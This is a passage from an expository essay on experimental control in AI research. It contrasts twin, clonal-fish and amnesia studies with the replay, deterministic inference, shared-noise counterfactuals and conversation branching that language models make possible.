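# Experimental control that AI subjects allow and people and animals do not

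## What a controlled experiment needs, and what people and animals cannot give it

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. Researchers now experiment on these models much as psychologists experiment on people, but they can do many things with a model that they can't do with a living subject. A researcher can put a model through exactly the same episode twice. She can copy it in the middle of a conversation and give only one copy a piece of news, generate thousands of continuations from the same point, or train a second model on data that differ from the first model's in one chosen respect. How useful these options are depends on what she wants to find out and why that is so hard to find out with living subjects.

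### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a school tries a new arithmetic course on one fourth-grader and wants to know whether it helped. At the end of the year, the school can see the child's test score, but not the score the same child would have got that year on the ordinary course, because the child did not take it. The statistician Paul Holland used this example in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) and named the difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

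Write Y(1) for the score the child would get with the new course and Y(0) for the score without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The effect of the course on this child is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Holland writes the effect of a treatment as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where u is the unit (a child, a mouse, a plot of land), t is the treatment and c is the control. An experimenter can observe only one of the two terms for any given unit. An effect is always relative to some alternative, so we can't say what a course did until we specify what we are comparing it with.

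Holland describes two ways round the problem. What he calls the statistical solution gives up on the individual child and settles for an average over many. The experimenter assigns children to the two courses at random and compares the groups, which estimates

T = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population. The randomness does real work here. If keen parents pick the new course for their children, the treated group would probably have scored higher anyway. Suppose the course adds the same amount to every child's score. The naive comparison of the two groups then yields T plus a second term, the gap in Y(0) between those who took the course and those who did not. Parental keenness in this case is a confound, meaning a factor that varies with the treatment and could explain the result instead of it. A random draw cuts the link between the treatment and every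 confound at once, including those nobody has thought of.

T is limited because it is an average. A course that raises half the scores by ten points and lowers the other half by ten has an average effect of zero. Holland says that when effects vary a lot between units, T may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully the experimenter estimates it.

Holland's other solution, the scientific one, gives the effect on an individual unit but depends on assumptions. One version uses the same unit twice. When someone flicks a light switch and the lamp comes on, then flicks it back and the lamp goes off, most people will feel that they have seen both potential outcomes. They are assuming temporal stability (the lamp would respond the same way now as a minute ago) and causal transience (the earlier flick doesn't change the lamp's response to the later one). Another version uses two units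 and assumes unit homogeneity (both would respond identically to the same treatment). Physicists and engineers achieve a lot with these assumptions, but Holland warns that nobody can test them outright, and careful preparation can only make them plausible.

Psychology has relied mostly on averages over random groups, because people differ from one another and change with what happens to them. Biologists and psychologists have nonetheless tried hard to find or make living subjects that satisfy Holland's assumptions, and we can fairly judge what a copyable subject adds by how close they came.

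### Looking for two subjects alike

Identical twins start from one fertilised egg, so a researcher could treat one twin and use the other as the missing Y(0), but the twins have led separate lives by the time they enrol, and no researcher controlled those lives. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, a study of mice, cites the limits of human twin research as its reason for using animals: following people for years is difficult, and scientists can neither measure a human brain in enough depth nor manipulate the processes that make one twin diverge from the other.

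Inbred mice come closer to meeting the homogeneity assumption. Generations of mating between close relatives have made the animals of one strain nearly identical genetically, and a laboratory can order them by the hundred. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, tested the assumption under conditions about as favorable as possible. They tested 128 mice in each of three laboratories, in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, using eight genotypes, including a strain that lacks the gene for one serotonin receptor. The laboratories matched their apparatus, food, bedding, handling rules and cage-changing days. All three began testing on 20 April 1998, between 8.30 and 9.00 local time, when the mice were 77 days old. Every mouse took the same six tests in the same order.

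The mice behaved differently in different laboratories anyway. One of the tests was the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, where researchers take time spent in the open arms as a sign of low anxiety. When each factor is treated as the only one in the design, the laboratory accounted for about 21 per cent of the variance in that time and the genotype for about 8 per cent. The results for the mice without the receptor gene are more worrying, because the missing gene is the treatment and ordinary mice of the same background are the control. In the plus maze, the mice without the gene were more active than the controls in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ from them in Edmonton. With 16 mice in each group at each site, chance may account for some of these differences, but it is unlikely to account for all of them, because the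 interaction between genotype and laboratory was large on this measure across the eight genotypes.

The laboratories differed in their tap water, humidity and staff, among other things. The experimenter in Edmonton was allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout. Preference for alcohol, which the mice showed in their home cages with hardly any handling, was similar at every site, which fits the suspicion that handlers were influencing the results. But the swimming test showed no laboratory effect either, even though somebody had to put each mouse in the water eight times. In the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004), Crabbe concluded that a strain's behaviour often depends on specifics of the environment even when nobody can identify which ones. Large differences between strains held up well across the three sites, but a laboratory can easily get small effects wrong,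 and single genes usually have small effects.

Fish allow still tighter control. The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater species whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, bred from mothers who were sisters from one brood. They put some of the newborns straight into separate compartments of bare tanks, with the same food and water at 24 °C. At seven weeks they filmed each fish alone in an open arena on four different days. Roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how far the fish swam lay between individuals, so some were reliably more active than their clones. If genes and surroundings were all that made animals differ, the fish should have swum about equally far, apart from day-to-day variation. Two further groups lived with siblings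 for their first 7 or 28 days before isolation and showed much the same spread (the three groups had 31, 31 and 32 fish).

*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later study of where the differences come from, followed 107 clonal mollies for four weeks from the day of birth, with cameras recording each fish's position every second for twelve hours a day. Some of the fish lived in water that carried the scent of a predator. The scent made them slower and more inclined to shelter on average, but did not change how much individuals differed. About 27 per cent of the variance in time spent near shelter lay between individuals and 2 per cent between mothers. For swimming speed, the proportions were 6 per cent and 66 per cent. The mothers came from one clonal line and lived in similar conditions, and their own behaviour did not predict that of their young, so something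 other than ordinary inheritance must have passed from mother to offspring. The 66 per cent estimate is imprecise (the credible interval runs from 37 to 89, on 13 mothers), but it suggests that giving animals the same genes and the same tank leaves a good deal uncontrolled. Gallagher and colleagues concede that nobody can fully standardise an animal's experience from its first second of life.

Animals that start out similar can become less alike over time, which is a problem for experiments that need identical subjects. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, researchers used radio tags to track 38 female mice in one enriched enclosure for twelve weeks, and the differences in how the animals roamed grew over that period. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that in mice with the same genes and the same outer environment, each animal's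 pattern of roaming explained 20 per cent of the variance in new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Animals that share an enclosure still have different experiences because each goes to different places, and small early differences can lead to larger ones.

### Looking for a subject that starts afresh

Memory makes it hard to use the same person twice in an experiment. A volunteer who has been through a procedure once knows what is coming, and may have worked out what the experimenter hopes to see. Severe amnesia is the closest natural equivalent to a reset. *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?* (Rozin and colleagues, 1998) describes two patients who remembered almost nothing that had happened more than a minute earlier. On three occasions each, they were offered a second lunch ten to thirty minutes after finishing the first. Both readily ate it every time,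 and usually started on a third.

Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., lost most of his ability to form new memories when surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* reports that when he rated his hunger on a 100-point scale for six days, his ratings stayed near 50 both before and after meals. All eight comparison subjects felt fuller after eating.

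Amnesia is only a partial reset, though. Higgs and colleagues (2008) found that for amnesic patients who would eat several meals in a row, the food they had just eaten lost some of its appeal, as it does for anyone (*Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals*). Emotions can also outlast the memory of their cause. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus went on feeling sad or happy long after they had forgotten the film clip that caused the emotion. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes how the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. She was later reluctant to shake his hand again, although she had no specific recollection of the pin.

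Practice can also improve an amnesic patient's skills. Over three days, H.M. got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered having tried it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* accepts that he improved but disputes what many psychologists have concluded from this, because he received fresh verbal instructions each time. An experimenter who tests an amnesic patient twice is therefore testing somebody who has no conscious memory of the first session, but whose stomach, mood and motor skills may all still be affected by it.

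### What a language model is, as a subject

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds of this process.

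Three things settle what comes out. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training has fixed and that determine how the model responds. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, including its own earlier output. The sampling noise is the series of random draws. As a formula:

output = f(weights, context, sampling noise)

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, state the same dependence, with the proviso that no experimenter is intervening inside the model. They draw a useful consequence from it. Any lasting condition of the model must sit either in the weights or in the context. A new conversation wipes out whatever the context carried, and leaves whatever training put into the weights. (Some systems write themselves a memory file and read it at the start of every conversation,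 so a clean start has to leave that file out.)

The weights have a history of their own:

weights = g(training data, training seed, training procedure)

Training begins with random weights. A program runs through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights step by step to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. The training seed is the number from which the computer generates the random starting weights and the order of the data. Two models trained with the same data and procedure but different seeds are a little like two clonal mollies from the same brood, except that the experimenter knows the seed and can set it.

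The same weights can behave quite differently after different texts, so the sensible unit to treat as the subject, Holland's u, is the trained model together with the text it has been given. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated a well-known experiment on distributive justice with groups of AI agents in place of people. They found that the agents' judgments of fairness shifted with the underlying model and with the language their personas were written in.

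Holland's assumptions look very different for a unit of this kind. Temporal stability is no great leap, because the weights are a file and a file does not get tired or grow up. Causal transience holds because an ordinary conversation changes the context and leaves the weights alone, so the experimenter can discard the conversation and go back to a saved copy. As for unit homogeneity, two copies of the file agree in every digit, and anybody who has both can check. Most of what Holland had to call untestable has become a matter of comparing files, although small numerical differences between runs can still spoil an exact repeat. With the treatment as a change in the context, both potential outcomes are open to view:

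Y(1) = f(weights, context with the treatment, sampling noise)

Y(0) = f(weights, context without it, sampling noise)

If the experimenter lets the sampling noise vary and runs each condition many times, the result is again a difference between two averages. But these are averages over random draws from a single subject, whereas the psychologist's are averages over different people. Holland's worry that T may describe no actual unit is therefore much weaker for the model being tested, though it applies again when someone generalises to a different model.

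Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Most of the studies compared the machine with an identical copy that had not been through the same history. A psychiatrist has to reconstruct what a person was like before an illness, but researchers can still examine the copy. Schulz and Scheuber note that this comparison shows that the history caused the change, but not which part of the history did.

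### Behaviour from the outside

The idea of a separate field that studies computer systems by their behaviour is fairly recent. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan and colleagues argued for borrowing from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to explain what machine-learning systems do. Language models can take instructions and answer in words, which then allowed researchers to borrow more directly from psychology. In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues gave that name to work that relates a model's inputs to its outputs, including experiments that alter the inputs during training. They are wary of just giving a model a personality questionnaire, because the answers shift with the wording of the prompt. They prefer the tradition in which the experimenter works out beforehand how a subject would behave with and without a certain capacity, then builds controls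 to rule out other explanations.

The alternative to studying a model's inputs and outputs is mechanistic access, the ability to read and alter its weights and its internal activity (the values it computes while it processes a text). Outside researchers usually lack this access to closed models, because the developers keep the weights private and only let customers send and receive text. Some developers publish their weights, which gives full access to anyone with enough hardware. Even with full access, researchers are still far from understanding a model. The weights come without labels, and Hagendorff and colleagues judged in 2024 that a model's behaviour was often too complex to predict from what researchers knew of its mechanism.

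Behavioural methods get their leverage from the two formulas above. Replay holds every input still, to check that the same episode comes out again. The other methods hold some inputs still and change another:

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: running an episode again | Weights, context and sampling noise | Nothing |
| Branching: continuing from a copy of an earlier point | Weights, and the context up to that point | One chosen change in the context |
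| Resampling: drawing many continuations from one point | Weights, and the context up to that point | Sampling noise |
| Running many copies of one model | Weights | Sampling noise, and the starting context where the design calls for it |
| Controlled rearing: training otherwise identical models on different data | Training procedure, training seed, and the rest of the training data | One chosen feature of the training data |

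## Repeating an episode exactly

Replay, which repeats an episode without changing anything, is mainly useful as a check on the other experimental methods. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence to a prompt and the model gives a different answer. Before she attributes the difference to the sentence, she needs to know whether the answer would have changed anyway. She could never find this out with a mouse, but she can run a language model on the original prompt again. Even then, she may well get a different answer unless she has taken steps to reproduce the original run exactly.

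To repeat an episode exactly, the researcher has to hold fixed all three inputs in the formula output = f(weights, context, sampling noise). The weights are easy to hold fixed because she can keep the file. The context has to match token for token, including anything the software adds without displaying it. If the model searched the web the first time, the results became part of its context, so she has to feed it the recorded results instead of letting it search again. She can reproduce the sampling noise by saving and reusing the random numbers or the seed used to generate them.

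Although f is a mathematical function on paper, in practice it is a program running on a particular chip, often alongside other people's requests, and its arithmetic does not always give the same result for the same input.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Many researchers therefore set the temperature to zero expecting identical repeats, but often don't get them. Horace He and his colleagues explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

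Their explanation starts with addition. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240, so the order of the additions changes the total. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. He and his colleagues shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them up, and repeated this 10,000 times. They got 102 different totals.

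A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token it produces. These sums run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. A common explanation for results that differ between runs was that the total depended on which calculation finished first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the calculations that generate text. A GPU that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gives the same digits each time.

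The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. With a large batch, each of the processor's cores can work through a whole sum from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, shares them among the cores and combines the results, which changes the rounding.

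Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a researcher who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight may get different answers. Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle reproduce the output exactly, but ordinary users see only their own requests.

These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, for which the model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A slight change in rounding puts "butter" ahead, and the model then writes the rest of the recipe with butter in its context.

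Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a slip spreads in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests through a small model one at a time, then again amid other traffic, and compared the 512 tokens of each reply. The first few hundred tokens commonly matched, and some replies matched throughout. But once a single token differed, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

Raising the temperature and saving the random numbers doesn't avoid the problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that four models gave to each token when the other requests in the batch changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied appreciably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The same random number can therefore pick a different token. This is awkward for experimenters because the tokens most likely to change are those with a plausible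 alternative, and experiments often study such tokens, such as the one that determines whether the model agrees or refuses.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights. Each run used temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

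### Making the arithmetic repeat

The remedy is to make the calculations batch-invariant, meaning that the program adds up each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many requests it is handling. When He and his colleagues did this, all 1,000 completions were identical.

It slows the model down, because splitting up the sums kept the processor busy. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after some improvement. That slowdown is modest for a researcher with her own machine, but it may matter more to a company serving the public. Gond and colleagues tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular inference engine (a program for running models), and found that it processed between 24 and 36 per cent fewer tokens per second on large jobs. One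 customer's demand for exact repeats also slows everybody in the batch. With eleven requests running together, the engine produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode and 415 when just one of the eleven needed determinism.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast, slightly unreliable calculation and checks it every few dozen tokens by having the model process the new text again in a block of fixed size. The order of addition depends on the size of the input, so blocks of the same size always get the same rounding. If a token from the fast run disagrees with the check, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. It checks only requests that ask for exact repeats, and in the test with eleven requests it ran at 911 tokens per second. So providers seem to have no strong economic reason to refuse exact repeats to the few customers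 who want them.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes that engines already offer. By their definition, a mode is deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same state of the random number generator must produce identical logits (the raw scores that the program turns into probabilities) at every position. They tested SGLang and vLLM by varying the batch, how the engine split a long prompt, and how it used stored results from earlier requests. Most of the modes passed every test with one small Llama model, but all four that they tried with a small Gemma model failed some comparisons of every kind.

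One of their tests checked whether an engine computes the same logits when it generates tokens one at a time as when it reads them all at once as part of a prompt. A researcher who pastes an old transcript back into a model makes this switch, because the original run generated its tokens one at a time. On the Gemma model, the four deterministic modes produced identical logits for between 3 and 192 of 384 such pairs. The test is strict, since a difference in the last digit counts as a failure but will seldom change a token. Still, the mismatches are a reason to rerun an episode from the beginning where possible, and they also affect experiments that copy a conversation midway.

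Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also provide a machine-checked proof that relies on some assumptions about the compiler and the chip. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than either engine's ordinary mode. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher changes the hardware, the compiler or the number format. It also doesn't ensure that the output is correct, since an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition.

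### The engine as a hidden variable

One laboratory's f can differ from another's in more than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five inference engines and a reference program. They used the same weights, prompts and hardware, a temperature of zero and a batch size of one. On a set of school arithmetic problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with the Ollama engine. That gap of 16.6 points was the largest in their main tests, and gaps reached 17.2 points when they repeated the comparison on another type of graphics processor.

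Most of the 16.6-point gap came from how Ollama handled the prompt and chose tokens, not from rounding. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the text, even when set to pass the prompt through unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. It also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which presumably hurts arithmetic, where the working has to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. In the terms of the formula, the runs differed in both the context and the rule for choosing tokens, although anyone reading the settings would have thought both were the same.

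Rounding still affected the results when the settings were the same. On a science test of 198 questions, switching off the store of earlier calculations changed one model's score by seven questions, or 3.54 percentage points. Pape and colleagues found no engine that was best throughout, and no single numerical shortcut that reliably helped or hurt.

Differences between engines are unlikely to mislead a researcher who runs both arms of an experiment on the same engine, but they can when she compares her result with another team's. Her problem is then similar to that of the three mouse laboratories in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, except that she can list the differences between two engines and remove many of them if the other team reported what it used. Among 2,257 recent papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36 per cent named the engine.

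### Changing one thing and keeping the noise

Once a run repeats exactly, the researcher can change the prompt and reuse the same sampling noise. To do this she needs a sampler that makes clear what "the same noise" means when the probabilities have changed. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max rule. For each token t in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number g(t) = −ln(−ln u), where u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of

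ln p(t) + g(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives the token. With noise of this particular shape, each token wins with exactly its own probability, so over many runs nobody could tell the rule from any other correct sampler. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently used it to work out what a model would have written if something had been different.

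Suppose someone asks a model whether he should lend money to a stranger, and its next token can only be "Yes", "No" or "Perhaps", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The noise drawn for these tokens is 0.10, 0.90 and 0.40. The researcher then tries two other versions of the prompt. In one, the stranger has defaulted on a loan before, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. In the other, the stranger leaves a gold watch as security, and the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

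| Token | Noise | Original prompt | Has defaulted before | Leaves a gold watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | −0.69 + 0.10 = −0.59 | −2.30 + 0.10 = −2.20 | −0.22 + 0.10 = −0.12 |
| No | 0.90 | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 | −0.51 + 0.90 = 0.39 | −2.30 + 0.90 = −1.40 |
| Perhaps | 0.40 | −1.61 + 0.40 = −1.21 | −1.20 + 0.40 = −0.80 | −2.30 + 0.40 = −1.90 |
| Token chosen | | No | No | Yes |

The original run produces "No" because of the noise, though "Yes" was more probable. News of the default does not change the answer, but the watch does.

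Keeping the noise also makes averages more precise. Suppose the researcher runs n pairs, one run with the treatment and one without, and scores each run by some outcome. Write s1 and s0 for the standard deviations of the outcome in the two conditions, and r for the correlation between the two runs of a pair. Then

Var(difference) = (s1² + s0² − 2 r s1 s0) / n

*FlowCred* (2026) proves the same result, stated with covariances, for comparing prompts to a video generator. If the outcome is yes or no, each about half the time, s1 and s0 are both about 0.5. With 100 pairs and separate noise for every run, r is zero and the standard error of the difference is 0.071. If shared noise raises r to 0.8, which here means the two runs in a pair agree about nine times in ten, the standard error falls to 0.032. With separate noise, she would need 500 pairs to get the same standard error.

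Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies it to comparisons between different language models, and reports that sharing the noise can reduce the number of samples needed to tell which scores better. There is little to lose by trying. As *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out on the basis of an economic simulation, pairs whose outcomes turn out to be uncorrelated are no worse than independent runs. (By the formula, a negative correlation would make matters worse.)

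The benefit shrinks as the two texts diverge, because random draws at the same position are then used for unrelated choices. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and let the model write the rest again with the same noise. The new story followed the old one word for word for a while, but then Lyra lost everything for the sake of treasure, whereas Maeve got back her lost love. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after only a few tokens. Averaged over 4,000 rewritten replies, shared noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

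Paired runs can stop sharing random numbers sooner than necessary if the numbers are assigned carelessly. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulated epidemics. When all the random numbers come from a single stream, one extra infection uses up some of them, and every later event gets different numbers from those it had in the original run. Attaching each random number to a particular event fixes this. Chatzi and colleagues do something similar for text by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. That keeps the positions aligned, but an extra word early in one text will still misalign the words that follow.

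The researcher should also use new noise for each pair. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that when one seed is used for a whole multiple-choice test, the same random numbers favour the same answer letters on question after question. In one model's run, the proportions of A, B, C and D varied between passes through the test almost twelve times as much as they would have if the answers had been independent. A researcher who treated each question as a separate observation would badly overestimate the precision of her results.

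### What this run would have said

If the stranger had defaulted before, the model's reply to that person on that occasion would have depended on the sampler, and the table above shows the reply under the Gumbel-max rule. Another equally correct sampler draws one number between 0 and 1, lays the tokens end to end along that interval, and picks the token where the number falls: "Yes" from 0 to 0.5, "No" from 0.5 to 0.8, "Perhaps" from 0.8 to 1. A draw of 0.75 gives "No", as before. After the news of the default, "Yes" runs from 0 to 0.1, "No" from 0.1 to 0.7, and "Perhaps" from 0.7 to 1. The same draw of 0.75 now gives "Perhaps", where the Gumbel-max rule gave "No".

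Over many runs, both samplers will output "No" 60 per cent of the time in the new condition. No experiment on the model's outputs in either condition could show which sampler is right. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case. Statisticians say that such a counterfactual is not identifiable.

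The Gumbel-max rule does have an attractive property called counterfactual stability. If a token was chosen the first time, the rule won't replace it with another token unless the other token's probability has risen relative to that of the original. In the example, the probability of "No" doubled while that of "Perhaps" rose by half, so a switch from "No" to "Perhaps" seems perverse. But this argument rests on what seems reasonable, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate may depend on the application. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the rule largely by precedent, since it belongs to a family of models of human choice dating back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

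If the researcher ran the model herself, she knows which sampler she used, and there is a definite fact about what her program would have printed. I think this is a fact about the model and sampler together, because she could change that output by changing the sampler and leaving every weight alone.

Averages avoid this difficulty because they depend only on the probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues asked a model to invent census records, and the men and women in them had the same median income. They then switched each person's sex and generated the remaining details again with the same noise. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. The average change would be the same under any correct sampler, but the number of people whose income did not change might differ.

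The rule also favours the same token even when its meaning changes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a text adventure in which the model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear is replaced by a lion and option 2 now means facing it, shared noise makes the model more likely to face the lion. They propose carrying over a description of the choice, such as "cautious", instead of the token. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which description matters.

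### The objection from variety

Joshi and colleagues object to pursuing exact repeats. They argue that a language model gives a distribution over possible replies, so a single fixed reply for each prompt hides the most important information about the model. They report that tests with one deterministic run per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail, and that rare dangerous replies may appear only with repeated sampling. They want researchers to aim for stable distributions and stable meanings rather than identical outputs.

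A single run is a poor test for rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in 1 per cent of runs, a researcher who looks at one run has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and she needs about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Temperature zero is worse still, because repeating the run 300 times should give her the same reply every time.

But this is an objection to testing at temperature zero or testing only once, and exact arithmetic requires neither. A researcher can set the temperature to 1, draw 1,000 different seeds and get 1,000 different replies, each of which she can reproduce. If the reply in run 612 is alarming, she can remove a sentence from the prompt and rerun it to see whether the alarming reply goes away. Without replay, she would have to wait for a similar one to turn up.

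Variety from server load is also a poor substitute for proper sampling. The Feynman test used a temperature of zero, so the intended distribution contained one reply, and the other 79 came from rounding. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness from this accidental kind, and a researcher who wants to measure the former has good reason to remove the latter.

### Models behind an interface

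Everything so far applies when the researcher has the weights, or at least a provider who keeps them unchanged. Many of the models that people most want to study are closed, so she can't choose the engine or see the batch. She also can't be sure that she is using the same model as last month, because a provider may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 warning from OpenAI that identical requests could produce slightly different outputs over time. The company let customers set a seed and returned a "fingerprint" of the system's configuration, but promised only that results would be mostly consistent.

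A silent model update can also confound experiments that don't involve replay. If a researcher runs her control condition in March and her treatment in April, an update in between could produce a difference that she attributes to the treatment. She can deal with this as a psychologist would, by running trials of both conditions in random order over the same period.

She can also watch for changes by sending the same short prompts every day. If the provider returns token probabilities or their logarithms, these are more sensitive to changes than the text, because a token's probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and the token will still be the most probable. She first has to measure how much they normally vary, since Fu and colleagues found that changing the batch alone alters them. A shift well outside the usual range suggests that something has changed at the provider's end, though it may be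 the engine or the number format rather than the weights. Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing results on a closed model give the date, the exact model name, every setting and any fingerprint, and treat the results as true of that time.

Retirement is harder to deal with. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can reread the old transcripts but can't rerun the experiment, add a control that nobody thought of at the time, or check whether a surprising reply was due to rounding error. Only the company can do these things, if it still has the weights. Testing the successor is worthwhile, but it is a different subject, so a different result doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. Published weights avoid the problem as long as somebody keeps a copy and a machine that can run it, which is a good reason to repeat any important result from a closed model on an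 open one while both are still available.

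## Copying a conversation midway and changing one thing

Replay shows a researcher whether an episode comes out the same when she changes nothing. To find out why it came out that way, she has to change something. It is usually better to copy the conversation at the moment she cares about and alter one element in some of the copies. Each continuation from a copy is called a branch. If she instead edited the opening prompt and ran the whole episode again, the new run might never reach that moment.

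Suppose a hotel's chatbot wrongly tells a guest that he can't have a refund. A researcher suspects that the model refused because he had just threatened to leave a bad review. She saves everything the model had read before that reply and makes 400 copies. In half of them she deletes the threat. She then samples one reply from each copy and counts the refusals. If 60 per cent of the unedited copies refuse and 20 per cent of the edited ones do, the threat raised the refusal rate by 40 percentage points at that point in that conversation.

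The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 ]

where p1 and p0 are the rates and n1 and n0 are the numbers of copies. Here it comes to 4.5 points, so chance can hardly explain a gap of 40. If the rates had been 65 and 56 per cent, the gap would have been less than twice its standard error, and chance could well have produced it.

The untouched copies are the control group. The original run can't replace them because the researcher picked it for something odd that happened in it. If the model refuses refunds only once in fifty tries at that point, a single edited run that ends in a refund doesn't show that the edit had an effect, because nearly all the unedited runs would have ended the same way.

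She also has to be careful about where she cuts. If the guest made his threat at turn three and she deletes it but keeps turns four to seven, the model may apologise in those turns for something nobody said. The copy then contains off-policy text, meaning text the model would not plausibly have produced at that point, and the model's next reply may be a reaction to the inconsistency. She can avoid this by copying the conversation at turn three instead, but then somebody has to play the guest for the remaining turns.

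### What a complete copy contains

For a plain chatbot, the weights and the transcript are the whole state, because nothing else carries over from earlier in the conversation. To save time, the engine usually stores the internal values the model computes as it reads, but it can recompute them from the weights and the transcript, apart from the rounding differences that Qin and colleagues measured.

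As in replay, the transcript has to include text the user never saw, such as the developer's standing instructions. It may also include a chain of thought, the reasoning many models write before they answer. Some providers show outsiders only a summary of this reasoning, and some systems drop it from the context after each turn, so the researcher needs to know which parts the model could still read at the point where she copied the conversation.

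An agent is harder to copy. It consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and returns the results as text. Part of its state is therefore outside the text. The transcript may show that the agent saved a spreadsheet but not what is in it, so the researcher needs a snapshot of the disk as well as the conversation. She also needs the same versions of the tools and any memory files the agent keeps between sessions. If several agents work together, she has to save each one's context at the same moment.

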